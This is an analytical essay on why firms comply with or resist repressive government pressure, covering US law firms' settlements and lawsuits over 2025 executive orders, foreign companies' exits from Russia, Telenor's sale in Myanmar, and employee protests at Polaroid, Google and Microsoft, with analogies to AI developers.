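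Comparing a firm with its competitors can also help show whether it complies out of fear or to win favors. A frightened firm mostly wants to avoid attention, so it should censor about as much as everyone else, while a firm that wants favors should censor more and make sure officials know. The evidence from Bing's political searches and Apple's Hong Kong engravings is inconclusive. Both companies censored more than comparable services did, as a firm seeking favors would, but neither advertised it, and a nervous foreign firm might also censor more than it has to.

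A better test would be for a government to replace a vague rule with an exact one. A frightened firm should then stop censoring whatever the new rule allowed, because it would no longer have to guess, while a firm that wanted to please officials should keep censoring it. Governments rarely make such changes because vagueness serves them well, but China would provide this test if regulators published exactly which chatbot answers break its "core socialist values" requirement.

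## Which American law firms settled with the Trump administration and which sued

Between late February and mid-April 2025, the Trump administration punished or threatened more than a dozen large American law firms. Nine made deals with the White House, four sued, and one did neither. These firms hire from the same law schools, compete for many of the same clients and faced similar threats, so they offer a more controlled comparison than any of the German or Chinese cases. The comparison is still imperfect because the administration chose which firms to threaten.

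### The orders and the deals

During the 2024 campaign, Trump warned that his plans to prosecute opponents extended to lawyers, according to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). On February 25, 2025, he told intelligence agencies to suspend security clearances at Covington & Burling, which had ties to Jack Smith, the special prosecutor who had brought charges against him. He then issued executive orders against five other firms. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Rattles Top Law Firms Before Bowing Out of Court Fight* (2026) reports that the orders revoked lawyers' clearances, kept them out of federal buildings and threatened their clients' government contracts. The threat to contracts was probably the most dangerous, because it gave clients a reason to leave.

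Paul Weiss, a New York firm, was the only one of the five to settle. Its chairman, Brad Karp, went to the White House, and on March 20 the two sides announced that the firm would provide $40 million in free legal work for causes they both supported. Trump withdrew the order. Eight other firms then promised a combined $900 million more, although no order had named any of them. Some of these deals also ended inquiries into diversity recruiting by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against workplace discrimination.

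| Firm | Government action (2025) | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covington & Burling | Memorandum, February 25 | Neither sued nor settled | Memorandum stayed in place |
| Perkins Coie | Order, March 6 | Sued | Won, May 2 |
| Paul Weiss | Order, March 14 | Settled for $40 million | Trump withdrew the order |
| Jenner & Block | Order, March 25 | Sued | Won, May 23 |
| WilmerHale | Order, March 27 | Sued | Won, May 27 |
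| Susman Godfrey | Order, April 9 | Sued | Won, June 27 |
| Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank, Cadwalader, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | No order | Settled for $100–125 million each | No order |

When a firm settled matters in judging its decision. When Paul Weiss made its deal, one judge had temporarily blocked parts of an order against a law firm. By April 11, when the last five firms settled, three judges had each blocked parts of such an order.

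### The appeals

Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the order against Perkins Coie, writing in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025) that no earlier president had issued orders like these. The three other judges also struck down the orders before them. Their decisions were fairly easy because the orders openly stated why Trump had picked each firm.

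The Justice Department appealed, but on March 2, 2026, it told the appeals court that it was dropping all four cases, and the firms declared victory. The next day, the department asked to continue the appeal. The court allowed it to, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*, and the government filed its brief that same week.

Three judges heard the case on May 14. They had allotted twenty minutes to each side but asked questions for more than two hours, Texas Lawbook reports. The government relied mainly on *Lee v. Garland*, a 2024 decision in which the same court held that judges cannot review decisions about security clearances. A government lawyer said this applied even if a president revoked someone's clearance because of their race or because they refused to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie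 LLP v. DOJ, et al*.

Two of the judges, both Obama appointees, pressed the government on how far that power could go. The third, Trump appointee Neomi Rao, asked whether precedent allowed the court to decide the clearance question, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. The district court rulings were still in force at that point. The firms seem more likely to keep their wins on building access and contracts than on clearances.

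Eighteen scholars told the appeals court that the orders resemble tactics governments use in autocracies and backsliding democracies, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026). The administration's supporters see the orders as a response to large firms' politics. A lawyer at the Oversight Project, a conservative group, told Bloomberg Government that big firms had become weapons for liberal causes and wanted Trump to issue new orders covering the whole industry.

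### Morley on partners who can leave

John Morley, a professor at Yale Law School, thinks whether a firm settled or sued depended on what its partners sell and how easily they can leave. American legal ethics rules bar noncompete agreements for partners, so a partner can join a rival and take clients along. Each departure leaves the remaining partners to cover the same rent and debts from less income, which gives them a reason to go too. A firm can therefore collapse like a bank in a run, even if it was profitable when the first partner left.

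Firms that depend on mergers and private equity are the most vulnerable to government pressure. Their clients often need a federal agency to approve a deal, so they don't want a lawyer whom officials refuse to meet. They can also hire another firm for the next deal. Clients in the middle of a lawsuit find it much harder to change lawyers, and may like having a firm that stands up to the government.

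This fits the clearest cases well. Susman Godfrey does almost nothing but litigation, and Jenner & Block is best known for it. Kirkland, Latham, Simpson Thacher and Skadden have very large deal practices. Paul Weiss made its name in litigation but had been shifting toward deals before it settled. Perkins Coie and WilmerHale fit less well, since both also do a lot of corporate and regulatory work.

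Morley's argument explains which firms were vulnerable better than it predicts which would give in. The EEOC sent letters about diversity practices to twenty firms, many of them with large transactional practices. Only nine firms settled in total, so at least eleven of the twenty did not.

A record of opposing Trump did not reliably predict refusal. Karp had rallied more than thirty law firm leaders in 2018 against the separation of immigrant families, but his firm was the first to settle. Unexpectedly, firms that were punished directly were more likely to refuse. Of the five firms that Trump named in an order, four sued and one settled, while all the other firms that settled faced only the prospect of an order. This is partly because a firm without an order had little to challenge in court. A firm with an order had also already suffered some of the harm that a deal was supposed to prevent.

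### Why the firms did not refuse together

If all the leading firms had refused, the administration would have had trouble punishing them, because large companies, including government contractors, need large law firms. But each firm stood to gain by staying out of the fight while its competitors were harmed. Karp told his colleagues that other firms had been approaching Paul Weiss's clients and lawyers instead of helping the firm.

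Nancy Rapoport's *Scrappy or Strategic?* (2026) uses informal game theory to explain the settlements. In one game, people inside a firm compete over who will decide whether to fight or settle. In the other, the firm decides, taking into account what it expects other firms to do. She concludes that Paul Weiss's settlement was predictable given large firms' structure and values, and that the firms that settled later had already decided a united front was "a pipe dream".

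A chairman who thinks his most valuable partners will leave if the firm fights can't credibly promise other chairmen that it will fight. Each deal also made refusal more dangerous for the next firm, because it put one more competitor in good standing with the government. More than 500 firms signed a brief supporting Perkins Coie, but hardly any of the largest did.

Hayes described the same mechanism at Hutschenreuther, except that the porcelain company's chairman gave way after his main rival had done so, whereas the eight law firms gave way partly because they expected their rivals to. That expectation makes their deals a fairly clear case of preemptive compliance.

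### How the two groups fared

The best early numbers are in Lat's *Trump Deals For Biglaw Are A Data Point—But Not Destiny*. A data company tracked the number of lawyers in the American offices of the fourteen firms from March 1 to September 8, 2025. Headcount fell by an average of 2.8% at the five firms that made no deal, including Covington, and by 4.9% at the nine that settled. It fell by an average of 1.7% at the hundred highest-earning American firms.

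The 2.1-point gap between the nine firms that settled and the five that made no deal is weak evidence. Much of it comes from Cadwalader, which lost 11% of its lawyers, and A&O Shearman, which lost 10%. A&O Shearman was formed in a 2024 merger and had announced a 10% cut in partners before Trump took office. If the published figures are simple averages, the other seven settlers lost an average of about 3.3%. Among the firms that made no deal, Perkins Coie lost 8% and the other four an average of about 1.5%. The two firms that grew, Milbank and Simpson Thacher, had both settled.

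Six months was also too short to capture every departure, because partners receive much of their pay around the end of the year and unhappy ones had good reason to wait. Strom (2026), in *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later*, reports that 224 associates left Paul Weiss in the year after its deal, up from 128 the year before. Total departures rose by 70%, to more than 260, and hiring fell by about a quarter. The timing suggests that the deal mattered, though some litigators may have left because the firm was already shifting toward transactional work.

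Clients of free legal services were more clearly harmed. Soon after the orders, a lawyer at the National Immigrant Justice Center told a court that large firms had stopped taking new cases from the center because of "messaging from the White House". In November 2026, Law360's *How Nonprofits Are Adjusting To A New Pro Bono Landscape* reported that some big firms were still avoiding cases against the federal government. However, partners at Milbank, which settled, have argued against the administration over tariffs and over cities that limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement.

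### Was settling reasonable?

Karp's defense was that Paul Weiss probably could not have survived a long dispute, because clients would see it as out of favor with the government even if it won in court. A firm can accept this argument while being almost certain of winning its case. Suppose the partners value the firm's future earnings at $10 billion and think that suing carries a 3% chance of collapse. The expected loss from suing is then $300 million, more than the cost of doing $125 million of free work. A chairman is also responsible for thousands of employees who would lose their jobs in a collapse and had no say in the decision.

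Settling has cost less than it first appeared. Kirkland promised $125 million in free legal work, but it told three Democratic lawmakers in November 2026 that it had done 6,491 hours worth $11.8 million, less than a tenth of the total after nearly nineteen months. About $4 million of that went to the Commerce Department and $2.2 million to the Defense Department, according to ABA Journal's *Kirkland provided $11.8M in free legal work for Trump administration* (2026). The firm also turned down several requests, including one to work on renaming the Kennedy Center, the national arts venue in Washington. Kirkland says it kept its discretion and there was no quid pro quo. The lawmakers call the deal a "corrupt bargain", according to The Dispute Index's *Kirkland & Ellis free legal work for the Trump administration* (2026).

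Karp's argument is weak because it compares the risk of suing with no risk at all. On the same invented figures, a $125 million promise pays off only if it cuts the chance of collapse by more than 1.25 percentage points, and it is uncertain how much protection these deals bought. Kirkland said in a letter that nothing in writing set out the terms beyond Trump's own announcement, according to Raw Story's *'Implicit or overt threats'* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report. Such vague terms let the firm do little but also leave the government free to ask for more.

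Settling did not end the government's pressure. The American Bar Association, the main professional body for lawyers, had sued over the executive orders and asked for the communications of Boris Epshteyn, the Trump lawyer who negotiated the deals. In July 2026 the Justice Department responded by subpoenaing all nine firms that had settled and the four that had sued. Techdirt's *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (2026), quoting the Times, notes that some of the firms that had settled feared a new executive order if they resisted. The firms that sued also remained under pressure, but they at least had court rulings to rely on.

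The expected-loss argument also has no natural stopping point. If a small chance of collapse justifies the first deal, it justifies a second one on worse terms, since the firm is still worth $10 billion and the government can still threaten it. The calculation also leaves out the harm to everyone else, such as the immigrants who lost their lawyers.

Paul Weiss's decision to settle seems defensible given what Karp knew in March, though the chance of collapse was probably smaller than he feared. None of the four firms that sued collapsed, and the worst hit lost 8% of its lawyers in six months. The five firms that settled on April 11 have a weaker case, because they faced no executive order and had watched three judges side with firms that did.

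### Which AI developers would refuse

Following Morley's argument, I would look at a developer's customers before its stated principles. A developer that sells mostly to individuals and to businesses without government contracts is closer to Susman Godfrey. One inside a large technology company that needs approval for mergers and wants government cloud contracts is closer to Kirkland, and I would expect it to settle sooner. Paul Weiss's record is a reason not to rely on a company's past statements.

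The analogy between law firms and AI developers is weaker for employees. The most influential law partners could take clients with them if they left, and many of those clients wanted to avoid conflict with the government. AI researchers are just as mobile but don't bring customers with them, so if they object to the work, the threat of their leaving could push a developer to refuse it.

AI developers that a government has formally punished should be more likely to sue than those it has only threatened, as Anthropic did in 2026 after the Defense Department blacklisted it. The punished company's competitors would then have the strongest reason to make quiet deals, and a government that understood this could punish one company as a warning to the others. Although there are far fewer frontier AI developers than large law firms, the law firms' experience gives little reason to expect rivals to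 refuse together.

An AI developer that sues may also have a harder case than the law firms did. The orders against the firms openly stated a political motive, but a supply chain risk designation (a formal US finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems) comes with a security rationale, which judges are reluctant to second-guess. If the appeals court accepts the government's argument about security clearances, future administrations will have more reason to describe a punishment as a security measure.

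## Which firms leave a repressive country, and what their leaving achieves

A foreign company that objects to its host government can try to leave, unlike the American law firms, whose clients and licenses to practice were in the United States. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, tens of thousands of foreign owners had to decide at the same time whether to leave. Few were legally required to, because Western sanctions allowed most existing investments to continue.

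### How many firms left Russia

Two political scientists made the largest count, using company registrations. They listed all 42,720 active firms in Russia that were at least 10% foreign-owned at the end of 2021 and checked who owned each one on August 31, 2023. They counted a firm as having left if it had closed or its foreign owner had given up control, excluding transfers between companies with the same parent. By this measure, 33.3% had left.

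The two researchers call this higher than normal, because 25.3% of foreign-invested firms had left in 2020–21. But that figure covers one year, and the higher one covers what they describe as an 18-month period. If owners had kept leaving at the 2020–21 rate, with 74.7% of firms remaining after each year, about 35% would have left in 18 months (1 − 0.747^1.5). The records actually run for 20 months, from the end of December 2021 to the end of August 2023, and at the old rate about 38% would have left in that time.

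The researchers do not convert the two rates to a common period. They say only that the jump is "suggestive" of a break with the trend, and they test separately whether the same factors predicted exit in earlier years. The compounded figure is also rough, because the firms most likely to leave go first and the rate should then fall among those that remain. Moody's, whose database the researchers used, stopped updating its Russian records for eleven of the eighteen months, so some departures may be missing. Even with those allowances, the count is not good evidence that foreign firms in general left faster after the invasion than before it. Nearly two-thirds of them were small, and small firms often close or change hands.

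The war did change which firms left. Neither an industry's dependence on consumers nor its strategic importance helped predict exit in 2020–21, but both did after the invasion. The study is therefore much better evidence about which firms leave than about how many do.

Other researchers have followed better-known companies. KSE Institute's *80th issue of the regular digest on impact of foreign companies' exit* (2026), from the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks about 4,300 of them and counts an exit only when an official record confirms the sale or liquidation. By July 2026 it had found 565. IMD, a Swiss business school, wiiw, an economics institute in Vienna, and Stockholm School of Economics' *Navigating market exits* give very different shares:

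| Count | Firms covered | What counts as leaving | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registrations, August 2023 | 42,720 with at least 10% foreign ownership | Closed, or foreign owner gave up control | 33.3% |
| IMD, November 2022 | EU and G7 companies active in Russia | Divested at least one subsidiary | Under 9% |
| wiiw, two years into the war | Foreign companies in Russia | Complete exit | 9.5% |
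| Stockholm School of Economics, April 2024 | 3,342 companies that KSE tracked | Left, or said they intended to | About 42% |
| KSE Institute, July 2026 | About 4,300 companies | Officially confirmed sale or liquidation | 13.1% |

The Stockholm figure is so high mainly because it includes announcements. In autumn 2023 the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter used Russian customs data to show that goods from 14 Swedish companies had still been entering Russia, which in most cases contradicted the companies' public statements. Some replied that they were filling orders accepted before they decided to leave. Trelleborg, which makes industrial polymers, went back on its commitment to withdraw. The exposed companies' share prices dipped and then recovered, so investors gave them little reason to keep their word.

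The 565 companies confirmed to have left accounted for more of foreign business than their number suggests. In 2021 they earned 35.9% of the revenue and employed 42.8% of the staff of all the foreign companies whose finances KSE could trace. But new departures have almost stopped. KSE found 18 in the first half of 2026, and Russia.Post, citing the consultancy that used to be KPMG Russia, reports 23 exit deals in all of 2025.

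### Which firms left

Leaving usually means selling, so an owner who wants to go needs a buyer and, in Russia, the government's permission. The Russian state made selling expensive, especially for owners from "unfriendly" countries (Russia's term for those that had joined the sanctions), but did not seize foreign companies en masse. Owners from those countries needed approval from a government commission, had to sell at half the appraised value, and faced a 10% tax on the deal. A business appraised at $100 million would bring its owner about $45 million.

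The state took over the Russian businesses of four large companies during the study period: Uniper, Fortum, Carlsberg and Danone. All four had announced they were leaving and were negotiating sales when the government forced a transfer to buyers it preferred, so trying to leave could evidently be as risky as staying.

Four characteristics of a firm or its industry bear on who got out:

- Firms in consumer industries were more likely to leave. The two political scientists measured this by how much each industry spends on advertising in the United States, which puts film and drinks near the top and mining near the bottom.
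- Firms that already had a Russian majority owner were 5.9 percentage points more likely to leave, other things being equal. The foreign partner had an obvious buyer, and the state had little reason to object.
- Firms in industries the Russian state considers strategic were 4.1 points less likely to leave. The researchers identified these industries from a list of systemically important companies that Russia published during the 2008 financial crisis, long before it had any reason to keep foreign owners from leaving.
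- Firms in industries with a lot of fixed assets, such as pipelines and power plants, were less likely to leave only when the researchers compared broad sectors. Within narrower industries the difference disappeared.

The result for fixed assets is weaker than Vernon's obsolescing bargain would suggest, since he expected immovable property to keep firms from leaving. The consumer result fits the profit view well, because a drinks company that stays in Russia risks losing customers in richer countries, while hardly anyone boycotts a maker of mining equipment. But customers can push a firm to leave or to stay. Uniqlo's chief executive said its 50 Russian shops would stay open because clothing is a necessity of life, but the company reversed the decision within days after a public backlash. Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, announced that it was leaving Russia, then stayed after a backlash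 on Chinese social media.

### Home governments and public shaming

About three-quarters of the 42,720 firms came from "unfriendly" countries, and they were no more likely to leave than the rest. This seems to contradict KSE, which calls geography the most important factor in companies' decisions and finds firms from those countries much more likely to leave. The two findings probably concern different firms, since KSE tracks mostly prominent companies. KSE also reports only a simple comparison. The political scientists, too, found that among very large firms, those from "unfriendly" countries left more often, as did "unfriendly" firms partly owned by a foreign state.

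Officials in the United States, Britain, Canada and Estonia publicly encouraged companies to leave Russia, while France left the decision to them and Japan encouraged them to keep investing. Russia applied its harshest sale rules to the firms that Western governments were pressing to leave, which would hide some of the effect of that pressure.

Activists and academics also published lists praising companies that left and shaming those that stayed. The political scientists matched 16.3% of their firms to at least one of twelve such lists, and found that the listed firms were less likely to leave. Firms on shaming lists were more likely to stay, while appearing on a praising list made no difference. A list of companies that have refused to leave will include many that are determined to stay, so this is not evidence that shaming backfired.

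Knorre, Kuchakov and Skougarevskiy reached the opposite conclusion in *Stakeholder activism and foreign firm exit from Russia in 2022*. They found that appearing on the Yale School of Management's list raised a Western company's probability of leaving in 2022 by 12.7 percentage points, more than doubling the prewar rate. This implies a prewar rate of about 12%, less than half the 25.3% in the larger study, so the two teams evidently counted different kinds of departure.

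Knorre and his coauthors compared changes over time across groups of firms. This helps to remove lasting differences between, say, a famous carmaker and an obscure trading company, so their method is better suited to judging the effect of a list. But the Yale list also included companies because they had already announced they were leaving, which could inflate the estimate. Public pressure probably led some large Western companies to leave in 2022, but there is much less reason to think it influenced the thousands of small firms that activists had never heard of.

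### Whether a large Russian business kept firms there

A company that earned a lot in Russia had more to lose by leaving, but also more to answer for if it stayed. Most studies find that the financial stake outweighed the pressure to leave. Patel and Richter (2025), in *Self-interest over ethics*, found that companies with more business in Russia withdrew more slowly. Political risk slowed the more exposed companies further, though one might expect it to drive companies out.

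Pajuste and Toniolo (2022), in *Corporate Response to the War in Ukraine*, found a similar pattern in the first months of the war. According to their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the companies quickest to announce a withdrawal or suspension earned a smaller share of their revenue in Russia. Companies that faced larger boycott campaigns on Twitter were also more likely to pull out.

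By contrast, Sarkodie and colleagues found that larger companies with higher Russian sales were more likely to divest. They estimated that a company with 10% higher sales in Russia was about 4.7% more likely, in relative terms, to leave.

Several differences could explain the disagreement:

- Pajuste and Toniolo dated each decision by its announcement, and a company with almost no business in Russia can announce a withdrawal in an afternoon. A company with six factories may take two years to find a buyer and still leave in the end. If so, exposure would delay exit without preventing it.
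- Sarkodie and colleagues seem to measure how much a company sold in Russia, while exposure usually means the share of its revenue that came from there. A giant can sell a billion dollars' worth of goods in Russia and depend on the country for 1% of its income.
- The samples differ. Companies that only exported to Russia had nothing to divest, so a study that includes them will count many easy departures by firms with little at stake.

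Kadirov, Bardakcı and colleagues, in *The Corporate Honesty Effect and Its Boundary Conditions*, offer some support for the idea of delay. They found that, among companies that sell to other businesses, those more exposed to Russia were more likely to do what they had announced.

But delay cannot be the whole explanation. *Drivers of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2026) applied KSE's classification, which separates completed exits from announcements, to 1,158 listed companies. It also found that higher revenue in Russia made a full exit less likely. IMD's figures are consistent with this, as the companies that had left by late 2022 were on average less profitable than those that stayed. A profitable Russian business probably kept its owner there, and Sarkodie and colleagues' finding more likely reflects company size.

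Competitors' decisions also mattered. Three months after the invasion, researchers surveyed Japanese managers and told some of them what other companies were doing. Managers became more willing to withdraw when they learned that firms from a range of countries had done so, and less willing when they learned that Chinese firms were carrying on. Their reaction to the Chinese firms reflects the fear Hayes found among German industrialists, that a rival would be more willing to accommodate the government, though here no government had threatened anyone.

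### What became of the businesses

Most departures changed a firm's owners and little else. Foreign owners left 33.3% of firms. By August 2023, 5.4% of all firms had closed after their foreign owners left, and 27.9% were still operating under new owners. More than half of the firms with new owners had become Russian companies, and that is a minimum because some buyers had reason to conceal themselves. Firms from "unfriendly" countries were especially likely to end up with Russian owners, probably at very low prices.

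It is hard to say what the departures cost the Russian state. KSE estimates that Russia lost $125 billion in revenue from Western companies over the first two years, equal to 5.6% of its GDP. But when a Western owner sells a brewery to a Russian buyer, the revenue moves to the buyer's accounts, and the brewery keeps employing people and paying taxes. Western-owned firms that left in 2022 also accounted for only 3.1% of revenue in the Russian economy and 1.5% of its capital stock, according to Knorre and his coauthors.

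When a foreign owner leaves, the business does lose new designs, spare parts and investment. The loss takes years to show and does most damage in complicated industries, where the Russian state worked hardest to keep foreign owners. The firms that left most easily were therefore often those it could most easily do without. The philosopher Ó Laoghaire (2023), in *Let Slip the Dogs of Commerce*, thinks it isn't obvious that corporate withdrawal has hampered the Russian war effort at all. The two political scientists add that neither the departures nor the sanctions had strained the economy enough to undermine Russia's ability to fight.

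### IBM and General Motors in South Africa

American companies had left South Africa in much the same way. In October 1986 General Motors and IBM announced within a day of each other that they would sell their subsidiaries there. Both had signed the Sullivan Principles, a code of conduct for American employers in the country. GM sold to local managers, who renamed the company Delta and kept building GM-designed cars under license. IBM sold to a trust for its employees, and the business kept distributing IBM machines. After apartheid ended, GM bought back into Delta.

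South Africans could still buy the cars and the computers, so neither sale deprived the government of much. The sales did relieve pressure on the companies from American shareholders, universities and city councils that objected to their presence, and may have shown white South Africans how the world saw them. A paper in the Journal of Management Studies argues that for too many companies, leaving South Africa was a facade, as leaving Russia has been.

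Foreign banks did more damage to the apartheid government than GM did by leaving. GM's factory stayed in South Africa whoever owned it. But when Chase Manhattan and other banks refused to renew short-term loans in 1985, the country did not have the money to pay them back, and it suspended repayments on much of its foreign debt.

### Telenor's sale in Myanmar

Telenor, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million subscribers in Myanmar when the army seized power on February 1, 2021. The new regime ordered it to hand over customers' records. In July, Telenor agreed to sell its Myanmar business to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company.

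Telenor (2025) calls the sale of its Myanmar business the least harmful option left. It argued that a foreign buyer would keep one operator independent of the regime, preserve jobs and maintain service to hospitals and banks. The regime then made its approval conditional on local ownership. According to SOMO's *Telenor’s role in severe human rights violations in Myanmar*, the business went to a consortium of M1 and Shwe Byain Phyu, a Myanmar conglomerate with links to the military. The sale closed in March 2022.

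Selling a phone company, unlike selling a factory, gives the buyer records of who called whom, and from where. SOMO, a Dutch research group, complained about one such sale on behalf of 474 civil society organizations to the Norwegian body that hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. SOMO and the seller agreed in mediation that every option for selling carried severe risks for customers and for the 734 local employees.

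The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025) found that Telenor had not adequately examined those risks and should not have systematically put its own employees ahead of everyone else. It also concluded that Telenor could probably have protected more people by planning for a responsible exit when it entered the country. Telenor disputes several findings and says it acted under heavy pressure from the regime.

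The legal case against Telenor mostly concerns what it did before it left Myanmar. In September 2026 Norwegian police searched its headquarters and named it a suspect in aiding crimes against humanity. According to B.T.'s *Norsk politi sigter Telenor i sag om data til Myanmars militærstyre* (2026), the police say its Myanmar subsidiary repeatedly gave the regime customers' call records between the coup and the subsidiary's sale.

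That same week a Norwegian court allowed a class action against Telenor on behalf of at least 1,253 people, Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken* reports. The plaintiffs want about €9,000 for each customer, and link Telenor's disclosures to the execution of one prominent dissident and the imprisonment of another. Telenor replies that its employees risked prison, torture or death if they refused. It appealed in October, according to Cedar News' *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* (2026).

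Telenor could stay and hand over records one request at a time, or sell and hand over the whole archive. Destroying the records would probably have exposed the local staff to the same punishments. By 2021 Telenor had no good choice, and the National Contact Point seems right that it had better ones years earlier.

### The case for staying

Companies that stayed in Russia usually argued that leaving would hurt their employees and enrich the Kremlin. Rockwool, a Danish insulation maker, said in November 2022 that giving a healthy business to the Russian state or a Russian competitor would not end the war any sooner. Drug and food companies added that ordinary Russians needed their products.

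The first of these arguments has become stronger with time. Sellers were forced to accept discounts and most of the businesses kept operating, so a sale often did give a Russian buyer a bargain. The argument about employees is weaker, since those businesses presumably kept many of their staff.

Campaigners answer that companies that stay are funding the war. KSE calculates that international companies still in Russia paid at least $20 billion in taxes there in 2024. But a business keeps paying taxes after it is sold, so this is an argument for closing rather than selling. Few owners closed their businesses, and closing can lead to seizure.

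Waiting to leave tends to make things worse. Prusac's *A responsible exit from Russia has a deadline* describes how Rockwool was still in Russia in January 2026, nearly four years after the invasion, when a presidential decree took away its control of the business. Staying has also become less profitable. According to KSE's preliminary figures, the net income of foreign companies in Russia fell by 41% in 2025, to $11.5 billion, while the profit tax they paid fell by only 11%.

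Leaving seems to have cost the companies that did it less than many executives feared. Patel and Richter found no statistically significant effect of exit on companies' profitability, risk or borrowing costs. That may be because the companies with the most to lose stayed. KSE puts foreign businesses' direct losses in Russia at more than $170 billion, including write-offs, seizures and exit taxes.

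Whether a company should leave depends largely on what the government would lose. If a rival or a local buyer could run the business as well, leaving mainly protects the company's reputation and conscience. That may still be reason enough for a firm that doesn't want to take part in repression. If the company supplies parts or knowledge that nobody else will provide, leaving could matter a good deal, provided it takes them with it.

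*Redefining ‘Responsible Exit’ in the Context of the Crime of Aggression*, which Prusac led for B4Ukraine, a coalition that campaigns for companies to leave Russia, criticizes the public debate for focusing on whether to leave and neglecting how. The way Telenor left probably mattered to its customers.

### How an AI developer would leave

An AI developer that serves a country from data centers abroad has no factory there for the government to seize. It can block local users within a day, much as Google could redirect its users in mainland China to its Hong Kong site. Leaving should therefore be easier for it than for a brewer, and a developer that sells mainly to consumers in other countries should be the quickest to leave.

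Leaving becomes much harder once an AI developer has put its model or its users' conversations on local servers, especially under a local partner. Like Telenor, the developer would then have to worry about what it leaves behind, and a chatbot's logs can reveal more than a list of phone calls. The developer can avoid most of this by deciding before it enters what records it will store in the country, for how long, and who could read those records when the company leaves.

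## Whether employees, customers and shared codes restrain firms

A government can penalize a company for refusing its demands, so the company is more likely to refuse if someone else would penalize it for complying. People who think firms can stay able to refuse usually expect this opposing pressure to come from employees, customers, investors, or rivals that have made the same promise.

### Polaroid's passbook photographs

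In 1970 two Black employees of Polaroid in Massachusetts, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, discovered that the South African government was using the company's products to make photographs for passbooks, through which it controlled where Black people could live and work. That October they began handing out flyers to colleagues. According to Jovonna Jones, they wanted Polaroid to stop selling to the government, denounce apartheid and give its South African profits to African liberation movements.

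Polaroid first denied doing business in South Africa, as Polaroidland's *Polaroid and Apartheid* (2013) recounts. In January 1971 it announced what it called an experiment. It banned sales to the government but let its local distributor keep selling to everyone else, and pressed the distributor to pay Black workers better. It also fired Hunter. The ban officially lasted almost seven years, until it came out that the distributor had been secretly supplying the government. Polaroid ended its business in South Africa in 1977.

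*Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman 2003) credits the couple with forcing Polaroid to change its policy. That seems right for 1971, when American campaigners had mostly targeted banks. By 1977 Polaroid had other reasons to leave South Africa, because the 1976 Soweto uprising had set off sit-ins at American universities over investments there. The ban also achieved less than promised because nobody outside the company was checking what the distributor sold.

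### Project Maven and Dragonfly at Google

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, and Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, citing global competition in AI.

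Most Google employees learned about Dragonfly, the company's second censored search engine for China, from the press in August 2018. About 1,400 signed a letter asking for more openness about the ethics of their work, and hundreds later publicly called on Google to cancel the project. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate hearing that the company had ended it.

The staff's influence on Dragonfly is hard to separate from other pressures. Human rights groups and politicians of both parties, including Vice President Mike Pence, had criticized the project, and Google had no assurance that China would let it launch. But the project depended on secrecy, which is hard to keep when many employees object to what they are building.

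### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Some Microsoft employees wanted the company to end all its contracts with the Israeli military. They protested at its headquarters, and ChannelNews' *Microsoft Cuts Israeli Defence Services Over Gaza Surveillance* reports that they also protested outside executives' homes. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

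On August 6 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. In September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to the unit.

The protesters got much less than they had asked for. Microsoft fired several of them and, Amnesty International notes, continued to supply other products to Israel's defense ministry. Press coverage probably mattered more than the protests. The protests had gone on for over a year with little result, but Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article appeared. European privacy law may also have worried Microsoft's lawyers, since the recordings were in a Dutch data center.

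Microsoft's decision may have done little to stop the surveillance. The unit seems to have moved its data within days of the article, according to the Guardian text in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Even if Microsoft never restores the services, the unit may simply have changed suppliers, as the Pentagon did with Maven.

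All four protests won something, but mostly things the company could give up without much harm. They provide much less evidence about whether staff could stop a contract that mattered to the company's revenue or to its relations with its home government.

### Whether AI researchers still have leverage

Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon comes closer to that test. In April, more than 580 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. A third of the signatories stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. A day later, Google confirmed that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

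*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a DeepMind researcher as saying that the letter eventually had around a thousand signatures. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees at the time of Maven and more than twice as many by 2025, so the share who signed fell from about 5% to roughly 0.5%. Some employees did not know about the deal or the letter, which Google had not discussed internally.

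Nolan's sources give several reasons for the decline. Layoffs have made employees more cautious, and executives hope AI will replace some engineers. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which makes organizing harder. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, whereas in 2018 it would have been harder to argue that its competitors were doing the same.

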